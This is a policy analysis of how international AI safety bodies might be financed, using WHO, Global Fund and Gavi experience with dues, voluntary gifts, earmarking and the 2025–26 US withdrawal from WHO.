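# Lessons from global health financing for funding international AI safety institutions

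## The health institutions, the AI institutions and the ways they can be paid for

International organisations draw their money from three sources: dues from member states; voluntary gifts from governments, foundations and companies; and income from levies or the organisation's own earnings. International health bodies have used all three, some of them for decades, so there is a record of what happens to each source when a large payer loses interest or takes offence. Governments and researchers have proposed a range of international institutions for artificial intelligence (AI), a few of which now exist, but have said much less about who would pay for them. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Justin Curl, 2024) is an early attempt to estimate the cost of the proposals, some of which call for total budgets of more than $100 billion.

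### WHO, the Global Fund and Gavi

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations' health agency. It advises governments, sets health standards and coordinates the response to outbreaks. Its member states govern it through the World Health Assembly, which approves a budget every two years. The budget for 2026–27 is $4.2 billion, or about $2.1 billion a year (WHO, 2025). Actual spending can be well above that figure. In 2024, WHO had revenue of $3.17 billion and spent $3.76 billion, according to its *Audited financial statements 2024 (A78/18)* (2025), because its earlier budgets were larger and because it also raises money for emergencies through separate appeals. Most of WHO's income is voluntary, and membership dues cover less than 20% of the budget, according to WHO's description of its funding.

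The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria was created in 2002 and makes grants to health programmes in more than 100 countries. Its board sets the strategy and approves every funding decision. Donors and "implementers" (the countries and groups that run the programmes) have equal representation among the 20 voting members, and charities, companies, foundations and people affected by the diseases also have votes. WHO and the World Bank attend board meetings but cannot vote. The Global Fund says it spends more than $4 billion a year, but it will probably have somewhat less to spend over the next few years. The Global Fund (2026) reported that donors pledged $12.64 billion in the latest fundraising round and that the board allocated $10.78 billion of this to countries for 2026–2028, which is about $3.6 billion a year. Donor governments supply 94% of the money, according to the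 Global Fund's *How We Raise Funds*.

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, is a partnership of governments, foundations, companies and international agencies that began in 2000. It helps vaccinate more than half of the world's children, mainly by paying for vaccines in lower-income countries. These countries must pay part of the price themselves, which is called co-financing. Gavi's board has 28 seats: 18 for the partner institutions and groups of countries, nine for independent members and one for the chief executive. Gavi expects resources of $10.2 billion from 2026 to 2030, or about $2 billion a year, according to its *Financial update, including forecast* (2026). It assigns $6.3 billion of the spending to vaccine programmes and $0.7 billion to running costs. Direct contributions from governments, foundations and companies make up 77% of Gavi's funding, and special financing schemes make up the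 other 23%, according to MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations.

### Dues, gifts and earned income

An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state owes to an international organisation under the organisation's founding treaty. An agreed formula determines the fee, and a table called the scale of assessments sets each member's percentage share. Unpaid contributions are called arrears. WHO adapts the United Nations scale, which is based mainly on gross domestic product, to its own membership. WHO's *Assessed contributions* counts 196 members and associate members that must pay. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, instead charges each state by the tonnage of its merchant fleet, on the theory that the states that gain most from the organisation should pay most.

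Dues give an organisation income it can plan around, but their regularity also makes them hard to obtain. Curl observes that governments dislike recurring expenses they do not directly control.

A voluntary contribution is money that a state, foundation or company chooses to give and may stop giving. Donors often restrict it to a named purpose, programme or country, which is called earmarking. An organisation can therefore have a large income but very little money for the work its members voted for. WHO classifies its voluntary income by how tightly donors restrict it. In 2022–23, 6.6% came with no restriction, 6% went to broad themes, and 87% was for specific programmes within a fixed time. Voluntary money makes up more than three quarters of WHO's financing, so at those shares, donors had already decided how roughly two thirds or more of its total funds would be used.

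Earned income comes from sales or investments. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards, received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on their sale. Curl also reports that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, covered 20.9% of its 2024 budget with publication sales, filing fees and similar charges. According to Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026), Gavi expects $684 million of investment and interest income for 2026–2030, about 7% of its resources. Levied income comes from a compulsory charge that states place on some activity by law, passing the proceeds to the institution. As with dues, nobody has to be persuaded again each year, but unlike dues, the money need not pass through a yearly national budget decision.

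A replenishment is a method of collecting voluntary contributions rather than a fourth source of money. The institution publishes a target and an argument for it, usually every three to five years. Donors announce pledges, often at a summit, then sign agreements and pay in instalments. No treaty obliges them to take part, and a pledge is not yet a payment. The share of pledged money that donors actually pay is called the pledge conversion. By the end of March 2026, the Global Fund had received 86% of the adjusted pledges from its 2022 round and 8% of those from the next round, according to its *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026). Quite different kinds of institution can use the method. WHO, which has dues, launched a pledging round in 2024 to raise more flexible voluntary money.

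Front-loading also rearranges donors' money without adding a new payer. It means borrowing against future donor payments so that an institution can spend the money now. Gavi does this through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which sells bonds backed by governments' long-term pledges, as Gavi's *Innovative financing* explains. The governments still pay in the end, but the vaccines arrive sooner, and it is harder for a government to back out once investors have lent against its pledge.

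### Testing durability and independence

Durability here means an institution's ability to keep doing its core work when its largest funder leaves or cuts its payments. The test is what share of its income the institution would lose if that funder stopped paying, and how much notice it would get.

The Global Fund is badly exposed because it relies so heavily on the United States. Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* puts the US share of its total funding at 33%, and the US pledge of $4.6 billion is 36% of the latest round. Gavi depends less on any one government. Its largest donor, the United Kingdom, pledged £1.25 billion (about $1.7 billion) for 2026–2030, according to Gavi's *United Kingdom*. That is about a sixth of Gavi's expected resources, and nearly a third of the pledge comes from earlier commitments to IFFIm and money already given for other purposes.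 WHO recently cut its planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion after its biggest donor, the United States, withdrew, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*.

How much warning an institution gets before it loses funding depends on how the funding was promised. A treaty may require a state to announce its exit and wait before leaving. If a donor stops giving at the end of a funding cycle, the institution at least knew in advance that the money might end then. But a donor that fails to pay a pledge may give no useful warning, and the institution may already have made plans that depend on the money.

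Curl proposes a stricter standard for AI: an organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if all voluntary contributions stopped. WHO would find this very hard, because dues cover less than a fifth of its budget. The Global Fund and Gavi have no membership dues, so they could not meet the standard for long. How much this matters depends on the work. A fund can make smaller grants when contributions fall, though this harms the people who would have received them, whereas a body that inspects laboratories needs its inspectors every year.

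An institution is independent if it can reach and publish decisions that its funders dislike without losing the money it needs. The test is which decisions a funder can punish, and how. A member state can withhold its dues or leave. A donor can let a grant lapse or renew it with a narrower purpose. A funder with a seat on the board can vote against the budget or the director.

Curl repeats some observers' familiar accusation that WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an international emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. The timing of the declaration cannot show whether that was the motive. But the accusation includes everything the test requires: a decision, a funder who would dislike it, and a payment the funder could stop.

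Voting rules affect how much influence a funder has. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, each member state has one vote however much it pays. Gavi's donor governments divide their board seats among themselves according to what each has committed. Devex's *Scoop* reported that the United States lost its seat after withholding its funding. A government that stops paying Gavi therefore gives up its formal say in what Gavi does, which may discourage donors from withdrawing over a single decision. But this arrangement also gives governments influence in return for money, which would be awkward for an institution that had to judge its own donors.

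An AI institution might have to do that. Curl expects that any decision that appeared to shift the balance of power between the United States and China would upset one of them. If both were large voluntary donors, each could disrupt the institution's work.

### Four kinds of AI institution and their likely cost

The literature review *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals for international AI bodies into seven models. Four kinds of body are enough to cover most questions about funding.

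A scientific panel gathers experts to report on what researchers know about AI and its risks. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. An evaluation and inspection body tests AI systems or checks whether states and companies follow agreed rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A compute body owns, shares out or monitors the computing power used for AI. A capacity fund pays for AI skills, data, models and computing in countries that lack them. Of the four, it is the most like the Global Fund or Gavi.

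Curl estimated costs for six functions, borrowing his categories from Maas and Villalobos. The last column below matches them to the four kinds.

| Function | Curl's estimate per year | Closest kind of AI institution |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | $5–50 million | Scientific panel |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | None; a forum for negotiation |
| Standards enforcement | $50–500 million | Evaluation and inspection body |
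| Risk management and crisis response | $100 million–1 billion | None; an emergency service |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Compute body that owns computing power |
| Benefit-sharing | $1–10 billion | Capacity fund |

The match is weakest for compute. A body that only monitored chips would not need to build data centres, so its costs would probably be more like those of standards enforcement.

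Curl made these estimates by analogy. He looked up the budgets of 20 existing organisations, grouped them by function and gave a range for an AI body doing similar work. The budgets run from the IPCC's $10 million a year to the $3 billion that member states spend each year on the International Space Station. He calls them "imperfect proxies" and gives reasons to adjust some of the figures. The IPCC, for example, relies on unpaid scientists and publishes its main reports every five to seven years. An AI panel would have to report far more often and would probably have to pay its experts, so it would need a larger budget.

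The cost of evaluation depends heavily on the mandate, as national bodies have shown. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, set standards and awarded research grants, had a budget of £100 million (about $132 million). Its American counterpart concentrated on testing and had $10 million. Curl also estimates that an international body could earn some $10 million a year by charging about 45 companies roughly $200,000 each for compulsory audits. That would cover a fifth of his lowest estimate for the cost of standards enforcement and a fiftieth of his highest, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. He doubts that money is the main obstacle, since the few countries that control the supply of AI chips have little reason to hand that control to an international organisation.

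The billion-dollar ranges are the least certain. Gavi and the Global Fund are expensive because vaccines, medicines and diagnostic equipment are expensive. A capacity fund that subsidised access to existing AI models might cost much less, but the cost would rise quickly if it also had to bring reliable internet access to places without it. The cost of joint research likewise depends on how ambitious it is. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, was producing advanced research on $30 million of computing a year, while large technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. All these figures date from October 2024, and the estimated cost of keeping up with the companies is probably the most out of date.

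## Membership dues and what happens when a member does not pay

An AI institution that had to survive without voluntary contributions, as Curl proposes, would need to get most of its money from membership dues. WHO has charged dues since 1948 and has been trying to rely on them more since 2022. In 2025 the United States, which had the largest dues of any member, announced that it was leaving, and it has not paid what it owed.

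### How WHO sets its dues

The World Health Assembly approves a two-year budget and decides how much of it dues must cover. WHO then adjusts the UN General Assembly's scale of assessments for differences in membership. According to WHO, this means removing Liechtenstein, which belongs to the UN but not to WHO, and adding the Cook Islands, Niue and WHO's associate members. Finally, WHO bills each member for its percentage of the total dues.

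The UN scale starts from each country's share of world income. The UN lowers the shares of countries that have heavy foreign debts or low income per person, and the other members make up the difference. It also sets limits. No country pays less than 0.001% of the total or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. For 2026, the minimum share came to $6,890, which is what Dominica and Kiribati owed. Ethiopia and Bangladesh, at 0.01%, owed $68,900 each. Germany owed $39.2 million, China $137.8 million and the United States, at the 22% ceiling, $155.6 million. (The American bill is about $4 million above an exact 22%, probably because WHO reimburses its American staff for US income tax.)

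The UN revises the scale every three years, so a country whose economy has grown quickly can face a sudden jump in dues. China's share rose from 15.3% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and its bill rose by $50 million, about $27 million from the new scale and $23 million from a general increase in dues. Brazil's share fell so far that its bill dropped by $1.8 million despite the general increase. The main attraction of a formula is that WHO did not have to persuade China to make a larger gift.

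WHO's constitution allows the World Health Assembly to suspend a non-paying member's vote and the services it receives. The UN's rule is stricter. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, quoted in the *Letter dated 17 February 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), a member loses its General Assembly vote once its arrears equal two full years of contributions, although the General Assembly can make exceptions. The ITU has a similar two-year rule.

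The threat of losing their vote works on governments that want to use it. Shortly before the Assembly's decision on voting rights in May 2026, Iran and Grenada paid enough of their arrears to avoid suspension, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. But nine members had already lost their votes, including Afghanistan, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen. They owed about $720,000 in dues for 2026, or 0.1% of WHO's total. Most of them are very poor or at war, so the penalty was unlikely to bring in much money.

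### The long freeze and the plan to end it

Dues once paid for most of WHO's work. From the 1980s, the governments that paid the most insisted that UN agencies' dues grow no faster than inflation, and in the 1990s they froze WHO's dues in cash terms. They argued that a fixed budget would force the agencies to set priorities. The freeze also suited governments that preferred to give money whose use they could direct. WHO kept taking on new work and paid for it with voluntary contributions, most of them earmarked. By 2020–21, dues covered only 16% of the approved budget, according to WHO.

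In 2022, the Assembly agreed to raise dues in steps until they covered half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. The core, or "base", budget excludes emergency appeals and polio eradication. Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back* puts the goal at $2.182 billion. Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* quotes WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, describing the purpose as an organisation "free to say what the evidence says, without fear or favour".

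WHO members approved a 20% rise in dues in 2023 and another in 2025. *WHO Faces China Pushback on Member State Fee Increase* (Anderson, 2025) reported that China resisted the second rise at the Executive Board's meeting that February. Its delegate complained that China had no clear figure for the increase and asked for other options, some as low as 5%. Chile and Peru also worried about the cost. China later cited the weak world economy. It had a financial reason to object, since the new scale and the 20% rise together would increase its bill by 57%. Later in the meeting, China was one of two states still opposed, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*, while the 47 members of the African group supported the rise.

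The Assembly approved the dues increase without objection in May 2025, committing members to pay a larger share of WHO's budget. WHO had already cut its planned spending sharply, which helped win votes, according to *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025).

The plan is nevertheless running late. WHO (2026) lists three more increases, for approval in May 2027, 2029 and 2031. The last would not take effect until the 2032–33 budget, two years after the deadline members set in 2022.

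### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order to withdraw the United States from WHO. The formal notice followed two days later and gave 22 January 2026 as the departure date, according to WHO (2025).

WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues in full for the organisation's current fiscal year. WHO's members accepted this. In 2025 the United States gave notice but did not pay the dues. *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that it owed $260.6 million for 2024 and 2025. That is twice its annual bill of $130.3 million, so it had apparently paid nothing for either year.

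In January 2026 the Trump administration said it would not pay its World Health Organization (WHO) dues, according to Devex. A State Department spokesperson argued that WHO's failures had cost the country trillions of dollars and that Americans had already paid "more than enough" (The Express Tribune, 2026). The United States formally left WHO on 22 January, according to the US health department's fact sheet *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*.

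WHO's members have not accepted this. In May 2026, a committee of the Assembly agreed that the United States would lose its vote from May 2027 if it still had not paid its 2024–25 dues. The Assembly can suspend only a member's vote, so the decision implies that the United States is still a member. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, read it the same way, according to Health Policy Watch. WHO still describes the American notice as pending before its governing bodies.

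The size of the debt is disputed. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reported that the 1948 condition might also cover part or all of 2026. A full year's dues would bring the total to about $416 million.

WHO may never collect most of the American debt. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, WHO refused to recognise their departure and listed them as inactive members. They returned a few years later after paying a fraction of their unpaid dues. A later American government that wants to come back could negotiate a similar settlement.

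Argentina has also announced that it is leaving WHO, though it never reserved a right to leave. Before the Assembly took note of Argentina's letter, Health Policy Watch reported that members disagreed about whether the country could leave at all. The Assembly noted the letter in a compromise text, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Whether a treaty permits exit hardly matters in practice, because WHO cannot make a government take part or pay.

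WHO had to cut its budget long before the legal question was settled. It had planned to spend $5.3 billion on its base programmes in 2026–27, but lowered the plan to $4.9 billion in February 2025 and to $4.2 billion in May, a total cut of 21%. Headquarters lost nearly a quarter of its annual funding, and the regional offices' budgets fell by 14%. Particle News' *WHO Board Weighs U.S. Withdrawal as Agency Seeks $1 Billion* reports 1,241 layoffs and 1,162 other departures, together about a quarter of the staff. When members approved the smaller budget, WHO had secured only 60% of the money for it, according to Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*.

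A year later Tedros told the Executive Board that the restructuring was complete and the organisation "more stable", but that significant risks remained, according to WHO (2026). The next test is the vote on dues in May 2027, at the same Assembly that will choose Tedros's successor. One candidate, Indonesia's health minister Budi Gunadi Sadikin, said that countries must pay more, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026), though he also wanted WHO to rethink its spending instead of chasing replacement funds.

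### The 78% model

In early 2025, WHO chose to manage without the American share of future dues rather than bill the other members for it. WHO called this the "78% model", after the share of total dues that remains without the American 22%. Every other member keeps the percentage it already had, and WHO plans its budget as if the United States will pay nothing, even if the United States still legally owes the money.

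The figures below come from the tables that WHO prepared for its Executive Board.

| Dues for the year | 2025 | 2026, after the 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| All members | $578.1 million | $693.0 million |
| United States | $130.3 million | $155.6 million |
| All members except the United States | $447.8 million | $537.4 million |

Without the United States, WHO's expected dues for 2026 fall from $693.0 million to $537.4 million. That is 7% less than the total dues for 2025, even though the remaining members agreed to pay 20% more. Their $89.6 million increase replaces about two thirds of the $130.3 million the United States owed for 2025. More than half of the increase comes from China.

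Sharing out the missing $155.6 million would have raised every other member's bill by a further 29%. China would have owed about $178 million and Germany about $51 million. Combined with the 20% increase that members went on to approve, bills would have risen by an average of 55% in a single year. China's share would also have reached almost 26%, above the 22% ceiling. If WHO had kept the ceiling, the remaining members would have had to cover China's excess as well, raising their bills by about 35% instead of 29%. Some members were already objecting to the 20% increase, which is probably why WHO did not ask them to cover the missing money too.

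The loss of American dues also makes the 50% target much harder to reach. Two years of dues without the United States come to $1.07 billion, or about 26% of the $4.2 billion budget. (Anderson reported 40%, but the share in WHO's tables is only 33% even if the United States pays.) If the three remaining increases were also 20% each, dues would reach about $1.86 billion, which is 44% of a $4.2 billion budget and less of a larger one. With the United States paying, the same increases would bring dues to about $2.4 billion and pass the target easily.

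A target set as a share of the budget can also mislead. Dues from all members would have covered about 26% of WHO's original $5.3 billion budget, and dues without the United States cover about 26% of the reduced budget. By that measure, WHO is no more dependent on its donors than it would have been before, even though it has lost a fifth of its budget.

### How durable dues really are

The American withdrawal from WHO shows that a legal duty to pay dues does not guarantee payment. The United States had to give a year's notice and settle its bill before leaving, which should have given WHO a year of income while it adjusted. It gave notice but stopped paying its dues as completely as its voluntary contributions, and its 2024 dues were already overdue when Trump took office. WHO has a legal claim to the money but no way to enforce it.

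The UN has the same problem on a larger scale. The United States owed it $4.26 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which drew on figures from the Congressional Research Service. Part of the peacekeeping debt comes from a 1994 law in which Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25%. The UN's formula currently sets that share at 26.15%, so the debt grows even when the United States pays all that its own law allows. Other members also pay late. In December 2025, only 145 of the UN's 193 members had paid that year's dues in full, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025).

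Late payment makes an organisation more dependent on its donors. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that slower collection of dues increased its reliance on tightly earmarked voluntary contributions. WHO can use dues to fill funding gaps wherever they occur, so those gaps remain when dues don't arrive.

More encouragingly, members other than the United States had paid roughly 88% of what they owed, and they accepted a 20% rise in dues at a time when many governments were cutting foreign aid. Health Policy Watch reported that WHO was collecting only about 70% of its dues overall, with more than $184 million unpaid for 2025, of which the United States owed $130.3 million.

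*Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts spending on global health and crisis preparedness, while the country's WHO dues rise slightly. A finance ministry can reduce a future voluntary grant without breaking any agreement, but to reduce its dues the government would have to default and risk losing its vote over a sum that is small for a national budget.

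China is a similar case. In May 2025 it promised WHO $500 million over five years, and Anderson noted that it was unclear whether this included the increase in its dues. If it did, China would have owed about half of the money anyway. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) found that China had become the largest payer of dues but that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. In October 2026, 17 months after the promise, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, found no record of any payment towards the $500 million. The dues formula, by contrast, had raised China's obligations at once.

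Most of the American money that WHO lost was also voluntary. The United States had been due to provide $900 million for 2024–25, according to Anderson, and only $260.6 million of that was dues. Its dues for 2026–27 would have been about $311 million, or 28% of the $1.1 billion that WHO cut from its budget. Most of the rest of the cut probably reflects voluntary contributions that WHO no longer expected from the United States or other donors. If the United States had given all its money voluntarily, WHO would have had no claim to future payments.

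Dues hold up under ordinary budget pressure because most governments pay most of what they owe, even in bad years. But they offer little protection if a large member decides to leave. The damage depends mainly on that member's share of total dues, which is why a ceiling on each member's share matters.

Dues also have a mixed effect on independence. A member cannot earmark its dues to steer particular programmes, but a large enough member can still threaten to withhold them all. After the American announcement, Tedros answered Trump's criticisms at the Executive Board and invited further suggestions that might bring the United States back. According to Third World Network, several members disliked this because they thought it put WHO's integrity and independence in question. The move towards dues will also give the largest remaining payer more influence. China owes about a quarter of the dues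 WHO now expects, which is less than 7% of the base budget. If dues paid for half of that budget, China's payments would cover about 13% of it.

### A scale of assessments for an AI body

An AI body could copy the UN scale and charge its members according to national income. Governments already accept that scale, and the data behind it are public. But the scale doesn't account for AI development, so a rich country with no large AI developers would pay more than a poorer one that had several.

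The alternative is to base dues on the activity that the organisation oversees. The International Maritime Organization does this with shipping tonnage, and the World Trade Organization sets dues by each member's share of international trade. For AI, the closest equivalent would be computing power. This basis best suits an evaluation and inspection body, since the countries with the most computing power would create most of its work. It suits a capacity fund less well, because such a fund exists to move resources to countries that lack them, and ability to pay is a more natural basis for its dues.

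How much each country owes depends heavily on what the dues scale counts. The maritime scale charges the country whose flag a ship flies, wherever its owner lives. Many owners register their ships in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, so these countries are among the maritime organisation's largest payers. At WHO, Liberia and the Marshall Islands pay the minimum of 0.001% of dues, and Panama pays less than 0.1%. An AI scale would raise the same question about an American company's data centre in the Gulf. Charging the host country would be simpler to administer, but charging the company's home country would come closer to billing whoever controls the chips.

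Computing power would also be harder to measure than shipping or trade, which public registers and customs offices record. Governments have no agreed count of AI chips, and some might treat the number as a military secret. The dues would give them little reason to hide chips, because even a $70 million bill is tiny beside the cost of large data centres. Still, an inspector's count would be open to dispute if it also determined the government's bill. Computing power also changes much faster than national income. A scale revised only every three years, like the UN's, would soon be out of date, but yearly revisions would make the bills hard to predict.

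The largest problem is that computing power is concentrated in a few countries. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70% of the computing power that the scale counts, China has 15% and all other members together have 15%. The table below shows how members would split the cost of a body that spends $100 million a year, which is near the bottom of Curl's range for standards enforcement. When a ceiling limits one member's share, the others make up the difference in proportion to their computing power.

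| Scale | United States | China | All other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's scale for 2026–28 | $22 million | $20 million | $58 million |
| Computing power, no ceiling | $70 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Computing power, 35% ceiling | $35 million | $32.5 million | $32.5 million |
| Computing power, 22% ceiling | $22 million | $22 million | $56 million |

Without a ceiling on dues, the United States would pay 70% of the budget, and its departure would reduce a $100 million budget to $30 million. The other members would have to more than triple their dues to replace the lost money. Under WHO's scale, the same departure would leave $78 million, and the others could close the gap by paying 28% more. It is also hard to imagine the United States agreeing to a 70% share when Congress set a limit of 25% for peacekeeping costs.

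A 22% ceiling solves that problem but removes nearly all of the link between dues and AI, so the last row of the table is almost the same as the first. As long as both countries reach the ceiling, they pay 44% between them and everyone else pays 56%, regardless of the exact shares of computing power.

A ceiling of 35% keeps more of the link between dues and computing power, but it moves much of the American excess to China, which would then pay more than twice its share of the computing power. China objected to a 57% rise at WHO and would be unlikely to welcome this. Members could instead divide the excess in proportion to national income. The United States would then pay $35 million, China about $24 million and the others about $41 million. The two leading AI powers would still provide more than half of the money, and an American exit would leave the body with $65 million.

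Under any scale, the body would need cash to cover the first year after a large member stopped paying, since WHO's experience suggests that a notice period cannot provide it. A reserve equal to the largest member's annual dues would be $22 million under WHO's scale, $35 million under the mixed scale and $70 million under a computing scale with no ceiling.

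## Voluntary contributions, earmarking and donor influence

Voluntary contributions made up $5.9 billion, or 83%, of WHO's revenue in 2024–25, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), a guide from KFF, an American health policy research group. Donors decide how WHO spends most of this money.

### Flexible, thematic and specified gifts

WHO calls its unrestricted gifts core contributions, those for a broad area of work thematic contributions, and the tightly earmarked rest specified contributions.

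In 2024, donors gave $2.86 billion for WHO's programmes. Core contributions made up $277 million of this, or just under 10%, and thematic contributions $41 million, or 1.4%, according to WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025). Nearly all of the remaining 89% was for named programmes, polio eradication or emergencies. Core contributions had grown by $40 million since 2023, but thematic contributions had fallen by $66 million, so the two together shrank. (WHO usually records a gift when the donor signs the agreement, so a few large agreements can distort a single year.)

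| Donor | Voluntary contributions, 2024 | Of which core |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $447.0 million | 0 |
| Gates Foundation | $320.9 million | 0 |
| Gavi | $257.8 million | 0 |
| United Kingdom | $239.6 million | $189.3 million |
| Germany | $161.1 million | $18.8 million |
| China | $2.5 million | 0 |

The first five donors in the table gave half of the total. Britain gave 68% of all core contributions, so WHO depends heavily on one government even for its most flexible gifts. Some of Britain's and the Gates Foundation's money also reaches WHO through Gavi, which they both fund.

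WHO gets some flexible money from earmarked gifts because it takes a share of them to cover its overheads. It expected $662 million from this charge in 2024–25, compared with $398 million in core contributions. If a donor cancels an earmarked grant, WHO therefore also loses part of its general income.

### Which programmes get the money

The table below shows how well funded some of WHO's main programmes were in March 2025, 15 months into a two-year budget. The last two columns compare each programme's share of the budget for technical work with its share of the flexible money that WHO assigned to that work.

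| Programme | Budget | Funded | Share of technical budget | Share of flexible money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential health services | $1,535 million | 107% | 39% | 38% |
| Access to medicines | $319 million | 100% | 8% | 6% |
| Preventing epidemics | $324 million | 76% | 8% | 4% |
| Health data and innovation | $346 million | 63% | 9% | 11% |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies | $486 million | 58% | 12% | 14% |
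| Preparing countries for emergencies | $405 million | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Protecting people from medical costs | $113 million | 44% | 3% | 2% |

Essential health services include most of the work on particular diseases, which donors like to support. Emergency preparedness received half the money it needed, only a few years after a pandemic. Funding was also uneven across offices, with headquarters at 114% of its base budget, the African office at 69% and the office for the Americas at 57%.

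Donors are only partly to blame for this. WHO can move its flexible money to programmes that are short of funds, but it mostly spread the money in proportion to each programme's size, which is why the last two columns are nearly the same. The funding gap for work on medical costs was $64 million, about 3% of WHO's flexible funds for the two years. More than half of those funds had already gone on staff and contractors, which limits how quickly WHO can move them.

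Earmarking also makes funding totals misleading. In March 2025, WHO was $210 million short of its base budget but $317 million short of what it needed to pay its existing staff, because much of its money could not be spent on salaries. By the end of the year, it had raised 96% of the base budget and spent 85%, according to WHO's *End of Biennium Results Report 2024-2025*, which attributes the difference partly to earmarking.

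Polio and emergency work ended the period with funding at 172% and 167% of their original budgets. WHO warns against calling them overfunded, since those budgets were only estimates. By March 2025, WHO had raised its emergency budget from $1 billion to $2.76 billion in response to actual crises. The $1.58 billion it had received by then was 158% of the original budget but only 57% of the revised one.

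### The 2024 investment round

In 2024, WHO held its first pledging round for more flexible money, which it called an investment round. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he wanted WHO to be "less reliant on a handful of large donors", according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Secures $1 Billion at First European Investment Round*. WHO estimated that it needed $11 billion for 2025–28 and expected $4 billion of this to come from dues. Donors have pledged $3.8 billion towards the remaining $7 billion, according to KFF.

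The round did attract some unusual donors. *WHO receives over $170m in pledges by donor countries* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reports that Angola promised $8 million at a pledging event in May 2025, more than Qatar's $6 million. WHO left China's $500 million promise out of the total until the details were settled, and China's health minister said the sum would include its dues.

It is harder to tell whether the new money is more flexible. WHO's *Brief for philanthropic partners about investment round* encouraged foundations to replace small, narrow grants with larger ones, but it also widened the definition of "thematic" to allow more specific restrictions. A rise in thematic funding could therefore partly reflect the new definition.

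The UN Environment Programme tried this before WHO. It suggested a voluntary contribution for each member to make, hoping to attract more donors and more unrestricted money. In *Funding Global Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas reports that this worked at first but less well in later years. She doubts that the pressure on governments to earmark will ease, partly because they find specific projects easier to defend to their parliaments.

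### Does voluntary money cost independence?

Voluntary funding may give donors influence because a few of them give most of the money and any of them can stop. On this argument, officials avoid offending donors and so make some decisions that they would not have made with a secure income. There is good evidence that donors are few and that they leave. The evidence that officials change their decisions is thinner and comes mainly from individual cases.

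As of March 2025, WHO's ten largest contributors had supplied 57% of its funds for 2024–25. Individual programmes can depend much more heavily on a few donors. The United States provided about 18% of WHO's total funding but 75% of the money for its programme on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, according to GMA News' *Trump's withdrawal of US from WHO to impact global health*. The UN's counterterrorism office received more than 80% of its budget from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, according to Daugirdas.

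Large donors also change or cancel their voluntary contributions. American dues to WHO stayed between $109 million and $122 million a year from 2017 to 2024, according to KFF. Over the past decade, American voluntary contributions ranged from $105 million in 2020 to $694 million in 2022. When the United States announced its withdrawal in 2025, it cancelled several signed agreements, and WHO lost $259 million it had not yet spent. In its 2024 accounts, WHO set aside $335 million for promised contributions that might never arrive, up from $5 million the year before.

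Some of these changes have little to do with the organisation's conduct. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes a study of earmarked funding from 37 wealthy donor countries between 1990 and 2020, which found that far-right governments spent on average 30% less on international organisations than other governments did. An organisation can therefore lose money because a donor's voters chose a new government. This makes its income less durable, but it gives officials a reason to flatter the donor only if they think flattery would help.

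Donors influence what organisations work on, and many intend to. Devex's *How dependent are multilaterals on earmarked funding?* reports that in a 2013 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, donor governments said they earmarked money mainly to shape an organisation's agenda and to get more recognition for their gifts. The Gates Foundation gave WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024. More than half went to vaccines and polio, and relatively little to other WHO priorities such as chronic disease and health systems, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, which summarises a study in *BMJ Global Health*.

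The Gates figures cover only what the foundation paid for, so they don't show what WHO would have done without its money. WHO's members had made polio eradication a goal in 1988, before the foundation existed. Without the grants, WHO would probably have done much less on polio and about the same on chronic disease. The harm would be greater if the grants also drew staff and attention away from other work, which the figures don't measure.

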